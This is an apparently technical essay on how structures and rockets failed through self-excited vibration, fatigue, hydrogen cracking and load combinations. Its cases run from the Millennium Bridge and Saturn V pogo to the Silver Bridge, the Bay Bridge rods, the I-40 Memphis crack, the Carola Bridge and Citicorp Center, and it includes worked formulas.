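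The bridge had already met stronger winds without twisting, so something else must have started the motion. One suggestion is that a cable fastening slipped that morning, but engineers still disagree. Some mathematicians have revived resonance as an explanation. They point out that when a structure is non-linear, meaning its restoring force is not proportional to its displacement, a small change in the force can turn a small swing into a large one, which would explain why the twisting started suddenly. Green and Unruh object that such models simply assume a rhythmic wind force, and that other suspension bridges are also non-linear but remain stable in higher winds.

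Four months of use had made it clear that the bridge was too flexible, but had given little evidence of how it would fail, because the deck had stayed level from side to side in all its earlier motions. The inquiry convinced engineers that they needed to test such decks in a wind tunnel before building them.

### The Millennium Bridge and its critical crowd, 2000

London's Millennium Bridge, a shallow suspension footbridge over the Thames, opened on 10 June 2000. Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, by two engineers from Arup, the firm that designed the bridge, reports that up to 100,000 people crossed it that day, with as many as 2,000 on it at once. When crowded, the bridge swayed sideways so much that people had trouble walking and held on to the railings. The movement reached 7 cm, according to ENR's *New explanation given for London's wobbling Millennium Bridge after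 two decades*. The owners closed the bridge on 12 June.

Designers had paid little attention to sideways forces from walkers. Such forces are about a tenth of the vertical ones, and engineers assumed that in a crowd out of step they would largely cancel. To measure them, Arup had people walk on moving platforms in two laboratories and then on the bridge itself, starting with 100 people in July. Dallard, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2001), in *The London Millennium Footbridge*, reported that the sideways force depended on the movement of the deck. On average, each walker pushed with a force

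$$F = kV,$$

where *V* is the sideways velocity of the deck under the walker. This has the same form as the self-exciting force above, so every walker takes away some of the bridge's damping.

The critical number of walkers follows directly. A mode is one pattern in which a structure vibrates, and its modal mass *M* is the effective mass that moves in that pattern. If the mode has frequency *f* and a fraction ζ of critical damping, its damping coefficient is 4πζ*fM*. Together, *N* walkers subtract μ*kN* from it. The factor μ allows for people near the ends of a span, where the deck moves less, and is 0.5 if they spread evenly along a span that bends in a half-wave. Damping reaches zero at

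$$N_{\text{crit}} = \frac{4\pi\,\zeta f M}{\mu k}.$$

Low and Burnton restate the formula and recommend *k* = 300 newton-seconds per metre. Bridge Design & Engineering's *Engineers pinpoint cause of Millennium Bridge sway* (2000) gives the measured damping as about 1% of critical. Ingenia gives the bridge's mass as 2 tonnes per metre. Half the mass of a span is a reasonable estimate of its modal mass in a half-wave.

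| Span | Length | Sideways frequency | Estimated modal mass | Critical number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 81 m | 1.05 Hz | 81 tonnes | 71 |
| Centre | 144 m | 0.49 Hz | 144 tonnes | 59 |
| South | 108 m | 0.77 Hz | 108 tonnes | 70 |

*Foot force models of crowd dynamics on a wobbly bridge* (Belykh, Jeter and Belykh, 2016) gives a higher measured threshold of about 165 walkers. According to *Vibration of the London Millennium Footbridge*, Arup loaded one span at a time during its measurements, so the formula probably gives less than half the right number.

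The estimated masses are unlikely to be the main reason for the low estimate. Arup designed its repair for two people per square metre, or about 1,150 on the centre span if the deck is 4 metres wide. For that crowd and the same masses, the formula calls for damping of 19 or 20% of critical, close to Arup's own figure of just over 20%. The value of *k* is more doubtful, since it varies with frequency and 300 is a provisional figure for all frequencies below 1.3 Hz. A value of about 130 would raise the north span's threshold to 165, though a low estimate is safe for design. Low and Burnton also report that the sway did not always start as soon as the crowd passed the limit, as if it needed a small disturbance such as wind to set it off.

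Arup added dampers to London's Millennium Bridge because stiffening it instead would have meant making it about ten times as stiff. Dallard and colleagues concluded that any bridge with a sideways frequency below about 1.3 Hz could sway in the same way if enough people walked on it. A 1975 film showed the Auckland Harbour Bridge, a conventional road bridge, swaying under a crowd of demonstrators, but few bridge engineers knew of such cases.

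A bridge hardly moves below the critical number of walkers, so years of quiet use are no evidence that it will stay steady under a larger crowd. The Brooklyn Bridge was 120 years old when people crossing it on foot during the 2003 blackout felt it sway. Because damping falls in proportion to the number of walkers, engineers could in principle measure it with two small crowds and extrapolate to the threshold, but only if they already suspected that walkers affect damping.

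### Whether the walkers must fall into step

Arup explained the sway by synchronisation. When the deck happens to move, people find it more comfortable to walk in time with it, and the forces from their steps then add up. In 2005 the mathematician Steven Strogatz and colleagues built a model of this idea that treats each walker as an oscillator with a slightly different natural pace. In the model, the bridge's motion shifts the timing of the walkers' steps, and above a critical crowd size many of them fall into step as the sway grows. The model gave a threshold of about 160 walkers, close to the measured one.

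Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*, argue that falling into step is a consequence of the sway, not its cause. They imagine two walkers who put down opposite feet at the same moment, so that their sideways forces cancel. If the deck then moves left, the angle of both walkers' legs changes, so one walker's sideways push grows and the other's shrinks. This leaves a net force in the direction of the motion. A crowd can therefore reduce the bridge's damping on average even if everyone steps at random.

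Observations mostly favour this account. Belykh and colleagues found little evidence of synchronised footsteps on nearly 30 bridges that swayed under crowds, and the most definitive study estimated that only 20% of the crowd walked in time with the bridge. Instruments on the Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol recorded two sideways modes at once, neither at the average walking frequency. The Millennium Bridge's centre span also swayed at about half the usual sideways frequency of walking, which is hard to explain if the crowd had to be in step with it. Synchronisation may still strengthen a sway that has already begun, and in the 2016 model large swings required it.

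The critical number of walkers is the same whichever side is right. In the 2021 account, it is the bridge's own damping divided by the average damping each walker removes, a more general form of Arup's formula. But the dispute matters for testing. According to the 2016 paper, the US code for footbridges relied on a high static load and a test with a periodic outside force. A machine that shakes the deck at a fixed rhythm can find a resonance, but it does not respond to the deck's motion as a walker does.

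### Pogo in the Titan II and Saturn V

Liquid-fuelled rockets have a similar feedback, called pogo after the pogo stick. A small change in thrust stretches or compresses the rocket lengthwise, which changes the pressure in the propellant lines. The pumps then deliver more or less propellant, and the thrust changes again. Pogo can grow when a natural frequency of the structure comes close to a natural frequency of a propellant line. A rocket becomes lighter as it burns propellant, so its structural frequencies rise during flight and may match a line's frequency for only a few seconds.

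The US Air Force first flew its Titan II missile on 16 March 1962. About 90 seconds after launch, the missile began to vibrate at around 11 Hz, reaching 2.5 g. NASA wanted to launch astronauts on the Titan II and would accept no more than 0.25 g. The manufacturer's model pointed to the oxidiser lines, so for the eighth flight engineers fitted them with gas-filled standpipes to absorb pressure changes. Larsen recounts in *NASA Experience with Pogo in Human Spaceflight Vehicles* that the vibration rose to 5 g and shut down the engine early.

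The failed flight showed engineers what to look for in pressure recordings from ground firings a year earlier, and they found that the model had left out vapour bubbles at the pump inlets. The bubbles lowered the frequency of the fuel lines, bringing it close to that of the structure. Feedback through the oxidiser lines had partly cancelled the feedback through the fuel lines, but the standpipes weakened this effect. In November 1963, vibration reached only 0.11 g on a flight with suppressors on both sets of lines.

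The contractors for the Saturn V Moon rocket certified their stages as free of pogo. The rocket's first flight, Apollo 4 in 1967, seemed to confirm this. On the second, Apollo 6, the first stage vibrated at 5 Hz and the command module reached 0.6 g. Engineers looked at the Apollo 4 data again and found a smaller vibration they had missed.

Larsen attributes much of the difference to the payload. Apollo 6 carried a more realistic model of the lunar module, and the strength of the feedback rose by more than 50%, although the total weight differed by only 100 pounds. Urquhart (2010), in *Selected Saturn V History*, points to a change in the rocket. Builders had replaced its flexible oxidiser ducts with rigid ones because the flexible ducts were hard to make. The two explanations are compatible, and either change could easily have seemed too small to invalidate the first flight's result.

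NASA fixed the vibration in the first stage with pockets of helium in the oxidiser valves, but on Apollo 8 the second stage began to vibrate around its centre engine. On Apollo 9 this vibration reached 12 g, close to the structure's estimated limit of 15 g. NASA then shut the engine down early on each flight to avoid the strongest vibration. The vibration reached 8 g on Apollo 12, and analysts predicted that it would continue to limit itself. A suppressor was ready for Apollo 13, but fitting it threatened the schedule, so NASA flew without it. The vibration reached an estimated 34 g before a pressure sensor shut the engine down. Investigators believed that one more cycle of growth would have destroyed the structure.

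Several flights with moderate vibration had persuaded NASA that the structure could bear the load. But the effects that limited the vibration were poorly understood, so the next peak could not be reliably predicted from earlier ones. NASA afterwards treated pogo as an instability to eliminate. For the Space Shuttle, it required total damping to stay above zero under the worst combination of uncertainties, and it built a suppressor into each main engine. Flight tests were still necessary because only flight brought the whole system together. Engineers could not measure the system's damping in flight, however, so they could tell from a quiet flight that it had stayed above zero, but not by how much.

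### Falcon 9 in 2024 and Starship in 2025

On 11 July 2024, a SpaceX Falcon 9 failed to put 20 Starlink satellites into their intended orbit. It was the Falcon 9's second failure in 352 launches, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Falcon 9 Returns to Flight in Record Time*. Liquid oxygen had leaked from a cracked sense line, a thin pipe to a pressure sensor on the upper stage. SatNews (2024) reports that SpaceX blamed the crack on fatigue from strong engine vibration and a loose clamp. The engine completed its first burn despite the leak, but the damage prevented the second.

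The loose clamp may have been a workmanship fault in one unit, but the design relied on that clamp to keep the line from failing. Wöhler's tests showed that fatigue life falls steeply as stress rises, so a modest increase in vibration can use up a pipe's life within one flight. SpaceX decided to remove the line, according to SpaceNews.

Hundreds of launches had not exposed this weakness, partly because each upper stage flies only once. The flight record therefore consisted of many short trials, most of them presumably with tight clamps. Even 350 successes in a row would show a reliability of only about 99.3% at 90% confidence, which allows one failure in about 150 flights.

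SpaceX's much larger Starship was still in development when it made its seventh test flight on 16 January 2025. The flight was the first to use a new version of the upper stage, which carried about 25% more propellant, according to Space Odyssey Hub (2025). SpaceX lost contact with the stage just over eight minutes into the flight, and it broke up. The company's most probable explanation, quoted by SatNews (2025), was a "harmonic response several times stronger in flight than had been seen during testing". The vibration overstressed parts of the propulsion system, and leaking propellant fed fires above the engines. It is unclear from the public account whether this was an ordinary resonance or a self-excited vibration.

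SpaceX then fired the next ship's engines on the ground for longer than usual, as Fox 7 Austin's *SpaceX releases report on failed Starship test, sets sights on Monday launch* describes. It flew that ship before the investigation into the seventh flight had closed, and lost it at nearly the same point in the ascent. According to The Space Review, SpaceX blamed the second loss on a hardware failure in one engine and called the two causes distinctly different. Scientific American's *Can SpaceX Solve Its 'Exploding Starships' Problem?* describes the mishaps as essentially alike.

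Test flights expose the complete vehicle to conditions that a ground stand cannot fully reproduce, and SpaceX made these flights before accepting the design for regular service. But a ship that breaks up after eight minutes provides no evidence about the later stages of flight. If the next ship fails at a similar moment, engineers have to work out from telemetry whether the repair was inadequate or the first failure had hidden another defect.

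## Corrosion and cracks too small to find, 1967–2024

A crack in a bridge may stay hidden for decades, so the owner depends on inspectors to find it before it becomes dangerous. By contrast, a rocket that breaks up in flight transmits measurements until its last moments, and its engineers know within minutes that something was wrong.

### The Silver Bridge, 1967

The Silver Bridge carried a highway over the Ohio River at Point Pleasant, West Virginia. It opened on Memorial Day 1928 (Salasky 2013, *The Collapse That Led To The National Bridge Inspection Standards*). The deck hung from two steel chains instead of wire cables. Each link was a pair of eyebars, long bars with a hole, or eye, at each end. A steel pin through the eyes joined each pair to the next.

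At about 5 p.m. on 15 December 1967, an eye broke in one bar of the Silver Bridge's north chain. *Collapse of U.S. 35 Highway Bridge*, a summary by the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board, describes the sequence. The lower side of the eye snapped, and the upper side then tore. The other bar of the pair slipped off the pin, and the chain parted. Within about a minute, the main span, both side spans and the towers had fallen, along with 31 vehicles. Forty-six people died. The towers stood on rocker seats, which let them tilt, so the loss of one chain made total collapse certain, according to the investigators' 1968 interim report, quoted in Structure magazine's *Silver Bridge Failure 1967*.

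The metallurgist John Bennett examined the broken eye for the National Bureau of Standards. In *Metallurgical Examination and Mechanical Tests of Material from the Point Pleasant*, he described a small fan-shaped area on the lower fracture, covered by a dark oxide unlike the rust around it. This was an old crack, about 0.11 inch (2.8 mm) deep. Other cracks in the same hole generally seemed to have started at corrosion pits, although many deep pits had no cracks.

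The NTSB concluded that the crack had grown over the bridge's 40 years through stress corrosion and corrosion fatigue acting together. Stress corrosion is crack growth caused by sustained tension and a corrosive environment, and corrosion fatigue is fatigue that corrosion speeds up. In 1927, engineers did not know that either could occur in this class of bridge steel in ordinary rural air. The joint also hid the crack, and even at the time of the investigation, no inspection method could have found it without taking the joint apart.

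Given these findings, the designers can largely be excused for the crack but not for the collapse, because anyone who read the drawings in 1927 could have seen that each link had only two bars and that the towers depended on the chains.

The authorities immediately closed a similar bridge at St. Marys, West Virginia, and it was demolished in 1971, according to Sutphin in the state's online encyclopedia. A presidential panel had more than 700,000 bridges inspected and classified, according to a book quoted in US Deadly Events' *1967 — Dec 15, Silver Bridge Collapse*. The United States introduced the National Bridge Inspection Standards, under which states inspect most highway bridges every two years. Regular inspection helps against rust and visible cracks, but according to the NTSB, it would not have found the crack at Point Pleasant.

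### How large a crack a part can bear

Designers in 1927 compared the stress in a bar with the strength of the steel. That comparison leaves out the size of any crack, which fracture mechanics, a later branch of engineering, takes into account. For a crack of depth *a* under a stress σ, engineers calculate the stress intensity factor

$$K = Y\sigma\sqrt{\pi a},$$

which measures how severe the stress is around the crack tip. *Y* depends on the shapes of the part and the crack and is often close to 1. The part breaks suddenly when *K* reaches the material's fracture toughness, $K_c$. The critical depth is therefore

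$$a_c = \frac{1}{\pi}\left(\frac{K_c}{Y\sigma}\right)^2.$$

Doubling the stress divides the critical depth by four. Suppose a steel has a toughness of 50 MPa√m and *Y* is 1. The critical crack is about 25 mm deep at a stress of 180 megapascals (MPa; 1 MPa is about 145 psi), but about 3 mm deep at 500 MPa. The edge of a hole can reach the higher stress while the rest of the bar carries much less. These numbers are illustrative, but 3 mm is close to the depth of the old crack at Point Pleasant.

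Engineers usually describe the growth of a fatigue crack with the Paris law, after the American engineer Paul Paris:

$$\frac{da}{dN} = C(\Delta K)^m.$$

The left side is the growth per load cycle, Δ*K* is the range of *K* within one cycle, and engineers fit *C* and *m* to tests. If Δσ is the stress range, integrating from an initial depth $a_0$ to a final depth $a_f$ gives the number of cycles, provided *m* is not 2:

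$$N = \frac{a_0^{\,1-m/2} - a_f^{\,1-m/2}}{C\,(Y\Delta\sigma\sqrt{\pi})^m\,(m/2-1)}.$$

With *C* = 6.9 × 10⁻¹² (for depth in metres and *K* in MPa√m), *m* = 3, *Y* = 1 and a stress range of 60 MPa, a crack needs about 6.1 million cycles to grow from 1 mm to 25 mm deep. About 69% of those cycles occur before it reaches 5 mm. At 1 mm, the crack grows by about 0.26 nanometres per cycle, roughly the distance between neighbouring atoms in iron. Its growth rate is 125 times as high at 25 mm.

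The final crack size therefore has little effect on the life. A part that could bear a crack of 50 mm instead of 25 mm would last only about 7% longer, whereas an initial crack of 0.5 mm instead of 1 mm would add about 52%. The calculation is also sensitive to its assumptions. Doubling the stress range divides the life by eight, and salt water can raise the growth rate well above the value measured in dry air.

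### Damage tolerance and inspection intervals

In 1969 a US Air Force F-111 lost a wing because a fatigue crack had grown from a flaw in the metal that inspectors had not detected. Wanhill and colleagues link this loss to the principle of damage tolerance, in which engineers design on the assumption that cracks exist, so that inspection finds them before they become critical. As in Goddard's rule for spacecraft parts, engineers assume that a new part already contains the largest crack that inspectors could have missed, and that the crack is in the worst place.

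Engineers then use the Paris law to set the inspection interval. They calculate how long a crack takes to grow from the smallest size inspectors can reliably find to the critical size, and divide this time by two or more so that inspectors have more than one chance to find it. Suppose the part in the example goes through 200,000 cycles a year and its critical crack is 25 mm deep.

| Smallest crack that inspectors reliably find | Time left until 25 mm | Interval that allows two chances |
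|---|---|---|
| 2 mm | 19 years | 9.7 years |
| 5 mm | 9.4 years | 4.7 years |
| 10 mm | 4.4 years | 2.2 years |

If each inspection misses one crack in ten, and the misses are independent, two inspections together will miss only one in a hundred. But the misses may not be independent, because whatever hid a crack from the first inspector may also hide it from the second.

Hidden joints are a problem in aircraft too. The Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR took apart a corroded joint from a Boeing 727 that a Canadian institute had already inspected non-destructively. The earlier inspection had found only the most severe cracks.

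If a part is brittle or highly stressed, its critical crack may be too small for inspectors to find, however often they check. The eyebar at Point Pleasant was such a part. The designer has to lower the stress, choose a tougher material or provide another path for the load.

The method also depends on engineers choosing the right parts to analyse, because it sets no inspection interval for parts they leave out. During development of the MD-11 airliner, the supplier Rohr analysed the damage tolerance of the engine pylons. According to Aviation Week's *UPS accident probe finds trail missed clues*, Rohr classed the pylon's lugs, but not its spherical bearings, as principal structural elements, whose failure could destroy the aircraft.

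### Cracking under a constant load

The Paris law describes crack growth under repeated loading, but some cracks grow under a constant load. One cause is hydrogen embrittlement, in which a metal absorbs hydrogen and becomes less resistant to cracking. The hydrogen may come from damp welding electrodes, acid used to clean the steel, or corrosion. Its atoms are small enough to move through solid steel, and they gather where the tension is highest, such as at the root of a screw thread or the tip of a crack. Once enough have gathered, the metal cracks a little, and hydrogen begins to collect at the new tip. A part can therefore hold a steady load for days or years and then break without warning.

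In high-strength steel, hydrogen embrittlement and stress corrosion cracking overlap because corrosion can supply the hydrogen. The Toll Bridge Program Oversight Committee's *Report on the A354 Grade BD High-Strength Steel Rods* (2013) explains that both occur only when a susceptible metal, high tension and a source of hydrogen are all present. The committee used "hydrogen embrittlement" for failures within days or weeks and "stress corrosion cracking" for those that take years or decades.

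This kind of cracking does not start below a certain stress. In Materials Performance's *Roundtable Q & A* (2015), the materials engineer Yun Chung noted that this threshold falls as steel becomes harder. Harder steel is usually stronger, so a designer who chooses it to carry more load may get a steel that can safely hold less tension in wet conditions. A brief overload test will not reveal the problem, because the load must be held in the right environment long enough for hydrogen to gather.

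### The Bay Bridge rods, 2013

The new eastern span of the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge uses 96 steel rods, each three inches thick, to anchor two of its earthquake restraints to a concrete pier. A firm in Ohio made the rods in 2008, and workers set them in ducts in the pier that autumn but did not tighten them for more than four years. Rainwater collected in the ducts, and workers had to pump it out several times. In 2011, inspectors looked into rod holes with a borescope, a camera on a thin tube. *Evaluation of the ASTM A354 Grade BD Rods* (2014), by Caltrans, the California transportation department that owns the bridge, includes a picture of standing water in one of the holes.

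Between 1 and 5 March 2013, the contractor tightened the rods to 75% of their specified minimum strength, and the load settled at 68%. Between 8 and 14 March, workers found that 32 had broken. Caltrans reduced the tension in the rest to 45%, which may have prevented more failures.

The rods met the basic mechanical and chemical requirements of the national standard, but the steel was uneven, hard near the surface and not very tough. The standard for zinc-coated steel called for an embrittlement test, which technicians had applied only to rods up to 1½ inches thick.

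In 2003 the designers discussed the risk that hot-dip galvanizing, which coats steel by dipping it in molten zinc, would make the rods brittle. They first specified a cooler process, but a bidder pointed out that it could not handle such large rods. They then adopted the specification from another Bay Area bridge, where hot-dipped rods of the same grade had given no apparent trouble. Those rods were only snug-tight, so their record did not show how rods would perform under high tension. The Toll Bridge Program Oversight Committee found little written discussion of this difference.

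The source of the hydrogen remained in dispute. The committee's metallurgists concluded in 2013 that it was already in the steel when workers tightened the rods. A later test compared rods from the 2008 batch in salt solution and in dry conditions. The American Galvanizers Association's *San Francisco/Oakland Bay Bridge Update* reports that the test confirmed the rods would not have failed without water. The association represents the galvanizing industry, whose process was under suspicion, but a direct comparison of wet and dry rods is better evidence than an examination of broken ones.

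The source of the hydrogen affects how long the bridge's other 2,210 rods remain at risk. If the hydrogen had been inside the steel from the start, a rod that survived its first weeks under tension would be fairly safe. Caltrans kept the pier's other 192 large rods under tension for 30 days, and none broke. But if water supplies the hydrogen, a sound rod may crack years later when its protection fails.

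Caltrans concluded that the remaining rods were safe because the tension they carry is below their cracking thresholds. *Validity of Caltrans' Environmental Hydrogen Embrittlement Tests on Grade BD Anchor Rods* agrees that hydrogen from the environment broke the 32 rods, but disputes Caltrans's test methods and its reading of the results. ENR's *More defects discovered in San Francisco-Oakland Bay Bridge* reports that inspectors later found a broken rod at the base of the bridge's tower, where water had stood in the rod casings. The break had features typical of hydrogen embrittlement.

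The committee held the designers and Caltrans jointly responsible for the unsuitable specification, and the contractor and Caltrans for the missing embrittlement test. It could not find many of the contract's quality records, although the contract had ended as recently as 2008.

### The Interstate 40 bridge at Memphis, 2021

The Interstate 40 bridge over the Mississippi at Memphis opened in about 1973. A hollow steel girder called a tie runs along each side of each arched span and stops the feet of the arch from spreading. On 11 May 2021, inspectors checking the hanger cables saw that one tie had broken most of the way through. The bridge stayed closed until 2 August, and the emergency repair cost $10 million, according to Arkansas's transportation department (ARDOT, 2022). A complete break could have dropped the bridge into the river because the old design had no other path for the load,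 according to The Waterways Journal.

Santosuosso, McGormley and colleagues (2021), in *I-40 Hernando deSoto Bridge Fracture Investigation*, traced the break to two weld repairs made at the fabricator before the bridge opened. Hydrogen had cracked both repairs, most likely within hours, and neither crack had grown by fatigue. The lower crack was about 1 1⁄16 inches deep and 6¾ inches long, in a plate 1⅜ inches thick. The upper crack was larger.

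Inspectors tested this weld with ultrasound in 1982. They recorded one flaw, which they took for a harmless slag inclusion, but it was a crack less than a tenth of an inch deep. They missed the two large cracks in the same weld, and the investigators do not explain why.

The weight of the bridge alone put a stress of about 276 MPa on the tie. With *Y* = 1 in the fracture condition, this gives a *K* of about 80 MPa√m at the lower crack, above the investigators' lower-bound estimate of about 70 MPa√m for the plate's toughness. That estimate came from impact tests, and the steel was probably tougher under slow loading, but the crack may still have been close to critical from the day the bridge opened.

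Santosuosso and colleagues reconstructed three sudden fractures:

1. The lower crack ran up into the upper one and down to the bottom plate. It stopped before it reached the outer surface, so nobody outside the girder could have seen it.
2. The upper crack ran about eight inches further, and the fracture broke through to the outside and into the bottom plate. A kayaker's photograph from 2016 appears to show it, and drone video from a 2019 inspection certainly does.
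3. At some time after the 2019 inspection, the fracture cut through the rest of the side plate and the top plate. About 45% of the tie's cross-section remained, yet it held.

The likely trigger was a rare combination of cold and heavy traffic. When the temperature fell by 20 °F, sensors on the bridge measured nearly 300,000 pounds of extra tension in the other tie, about a third of what the full design traffic would add. The increase in the broken tie was about half as large. The investigators found no unusual cold between 2015 and 2019, and the bridge's coldest days came in the 1980s. Because the first fracture was invisible from outside, it could have happened long before the second.

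An inspection interval based on the Paris law would not have helped, because the cracks stayed the same size for years and then grew in jumps. But once the fracture reached the outside, inspectors could have seen it with the naked eye. UALR Public Radio's *How authorities missed the flaw that nearly brought down the I-40 bridge* (2022) reports that an internal investigation by the Arkansas department recommended new management for the inspection programme, and that two senior engineers who oversaw the programme retired the day the department released the findings.

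Engineers had known about this kind of defect for decades. Welds in the ties of two other interstate bridges cracked in the late 1970s and early 1980s, but makers didn't adopt thorough controls on hydrogen in welding until later in the 1980s. In 2011 similar cracks closed the Sherman Minton Bridge, which was also built with the high-strength steel T-1. The Federal Highway Administration then "strongly recommended" that states review their inspection records, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *US says steel in I-40 bridge prone to crack*. After the Memphis crack, it required non-destructive tests of critical T-1 members by 31 March 2024, according to TEAM Conference's *Inspection Non Destructive Testing and Load Rating of Hernando De Soto Bridge* (2023).

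### The Carola Bridge, 2024

At 2:58 a.m. on 11 September 2024, part of the Carola Bridge in Dresden fell into the Elbe. Nobody was hurt. The bridge had been in service for 53 years, according to Deutsches Ingenieurblatt (2025). It was made of prestressed concrete, in which builders run steel wires through ducts, pull them tight and fill the ducts with grout. The wires squeeze the concrete so it can resist bending. They are hidden inside the concrete, as was the steel in the stays of Genoa's Morandi bridge, which collapsed in 2018.

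MKP, the engineering firm that investigated for the city, names hydrogen-induced stress corrosion cracking as the sole cause in the summary of its final report, Stadt Dresden's *Gutachten zur Ursache des Teileinsturzes* (2025). The cracks very probably date from construction, when some wires stayed in their ducts for a long time without grout. Over the following decades, fatigue extended the cracks and wires broke one after another. One more wire broke that night, with no traffic load acting on the part that fell, and the rest could no longer hold.

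In his presentation *Carolabrücke in Dresden*, Steffen Marx (2025) reported mortar in the fracture surfaces. This is strong evidence for the age of the cracks, because the mortar could have entered them only if they were already open when the builders grouted the ducts.

Engineers had specifically examined the bridge for stress corrosion. They had also followed the rules for judging whether its concrete would crack visibly as wires broke, giving warning before the bridge failed. But the support section was under a high permanent load, and cross-girders shared load between neighbouring parts of the bridge. Together these prevented the warning cracks, and the visible concrete gave no reason to doubt the bridge's stability.

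MKP (2024) stated that stress corrosion in prestressing steel was unknown when the Carola Bridge was built. A writer in Deutsches Ingenieurblatt agrees and defends the designers, whose conscientious work he knew over many years. However, in December 1970, shortly before the bridge went into service, the NTSB's final report on the Silver Bridge blamed stress corrosion in a different kind of steel. The designers could therefore have known that bridge steel can crack this way, but perhaps not that their own wires were especially prone to it.

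According to MKP, acoustic emission monitoring is the only way to detect this damage and assess it reliably. Sensors on the concrete pick up the sound of wires breaking inside, but they cannot record breaks that happened before installation. Until the city decided what to do with the two parts of the bridge still standing, engineers monitored them (Ritter, Zeidler and colleagues, 2026). The findings are also going into new German rules for assessing stress corrosion, and Schacht, Marx and colleagues (2025) discuss how owners should treat other bridges with susceptible steel.

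## Missing strength that waited for its load, 1978–2026

The wires in the Carola Bridge lost strength over decades until they failed. A structure can also fail while it is as strong as it was at acceptance, if its designer made a part too weak and the load that breaks it is rare. An inspector who looks for signs of ageing in that part will find none, and its failure rate is constant as long as such loads remain equally likely from year to year.

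### How often two loads coincide

Most structures carry several loads at once. Engineers call the structure's own weight the dead load, and traffic, people and other temporary loads the live load. Suppose that a part can bear either of two temporary loads but not both together, and that each is at a damaging level 1% of the time. The share of time when both are present is

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A),$$

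where the last term is the chance of load *B* when load *A* is already there. If the loads are independent, that chance is still 1%, so they coincide 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. If one cause produces both, it is 100%, and they coincide 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year.

How long the structure stands also depends on how often the loads come and how long they last. If independent loads begin λ₁ and λ₂ times a year and last τ₁ and τ₂ years on average, they overlap about λ₁λ₂(τ₁ + τ₂) times a year. Two loads that each come once a year for 3.65 days will overlap about once in 50 years. If each instead comes 88 times a year for an hour, they will overlap nearly twice a year, although both pairs coincide about 0.01% of the time. A structure that fails when the loads overlap has a 98% chance of surviving its first year under the first pair.

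Building codes let designers reduce some loads when combining them, because the peaks seldom coincide. The reduction is safe only if the designer understands how the loads are related.

### Citicorp Center, 1978

Citicorp Center, a 59-storey tower in Manhattan, was completed in 1977. A church owned one corner of the site, so the structural engineer William LeMessurier put the tower on four nine-storey columns under the middle of each side instead of the corners. Behind the façade, 48 diagonal braces carried the wind load to these columns. LeMessurier had checked the braces for wind blowing straight at a face, which was all that New York's building code required.

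In June 1978 a student telephoned to ask about the columns. *The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis* (Morgenstern, 1995), the New Yorker article that made the story public, recounts that the call prompted LeMessurier to calculate the effect of diagonal winds for a class he taught. Many accounts identify the caller as Diane Hartley, who wrote a Princeton thesis on the tower. But Lee DeCarolis, then a first-year architecture student, says in *Citicorp Building* that he made the call and knew nothing about diagonal winds.

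LeMessurier found that a diagonal wind raised the force in half of the braces by 40%. Simple geometry gives about the same figure. A force at 45 degrees has a component of 71% of its strength along each axis of the building, and the two components add up to 141% in a brace that carries both.

The braces themselves could take the extra force, but their joints were weaker than LeMessurier had intended. He had specified welds, but in 1974 his New York office accepted the steel contractor's proposal to use bolts, which are cheaper and usually just as safe. He learned of the change only in May 1978. A joint has to resist the tension from the wind minus the compression from the building's weight, and the weight does not increase when the wind does. If the wind pulls with 100 units and the weight presses with 75, the bolts carry 25. If the pull rises to 140, the bolts carry 65, which is 160% more,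 the same increase LeMessurier calculated for Citicorp's bolts.

The usual standard includes a safety factor for this effect. But LeMessurier's team had classed the braces as trusses instead of columns, and trusses were exempt. The team had also sized the bolts only for face winds.

LeMessurier used wind-tunnel results and weather records to estimate how severe a storm would break the weakest joint, on the 30th floor, which he thought would bring down the whole tower. The tower had a tuned mass damper, a 410-ton block of concrete on springs that reduced the tower's sway. The percentages below follow from his estimates if each year is independent of the others.

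| State of the tower | Average time between storms of the critical strength | Chance of such a storm in one year | Chance in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair, damper off | 16 years | 6.3% | 96% |
| Before repair, damper running | 55 years | 1.8% | 60% |
| 1 September 1978, worst joints repaired, damper running | 200 years | 0.5% | 22% |
| After repair, damper off | 700 years | 0.14% | 7% |

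The damper ran on electricity, and a storm strong enough to threaten the joints might also cut the power, so the 55-year estimate was too optimistic unless the damper had its own supply. LeMessurier arranged emergency generators. Leslie Robertson, the engineer the insurers' lawyers brought in, refused to count on the damper at all.

From August to October 1978, crews working at night welded two-inch-thick steel plates over more than 200 joints. LeMessurier told city officials the whole truth, and the bank planned with the police, the mayor's emergency office and the Red Cross to evacuate the neighbourhood if a high wind threatened. Tenants and newspapers heard only that engineers had recommended extra welding and that they saw no danger. A newspaper strike then stopped reporters from asking more, and the public did not learn the full story for 17 years.

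It is still unclear who was responsible for the bolts, even though the tower's designer, LeMessurier, admitted the mistake when the building was a year old. ENR's *Author Details Citicorp Tower Design Error and the Race to Fix It*, a review of a book by Michael Greenburg, reports that LeMessurier said he was not consulted about the change and never knew who did the calculations for it. A member of the firm that shared his New York office blamed LeMessurier's firm.

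### Whether the tower was in danger

Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) have since questioned whether diagonal winds were the problem. In *Wind Effects on a Tall Building with Square Cross-Section*, Park, Duthinh and colleagues (2019) modelled a similar tower using pressures that a Japanese laboratory measured at 400 points on a wind-tunnel model, 1,000 times a second. They calculated the force in each member at every instant instead of adding up separate maximum loads. Diagonal winds put 20% to 30% less force on the legs than face winds did, and loaded the braces they checked about a quarter less heavily relative to their capacity.

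Wind pushes a tall building downwind, and vortices shed from the building's sides rock it across the wind. In the model, this rocking was strongest when the wind struck a face squarely. The peak loads along and across the wind came at different times, so adding the two maxima overstated the real load.

Duthinh (2020), in *Modern reassessment of the Citicorp Building design wind loads*, concludes that engineers need not consider the load combinations feared in 1978 for any realistic storm. In Duthinh's reconstruction, LeMessurier treated a diagonal wind as full winds on two faces at once, both steady and perfectly correlated, which doubled the calculated force in some braces. Duthinh finds the mistake surprising because LeMessurier had consulted Alan Davenport, a wind engineer who had helped develop the statistics of fluctuating wind loads. According to Morgenstern, Davenport's laboratory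 had told LeMessurier that the increase could exceed 40% once the tower began to vibrate.

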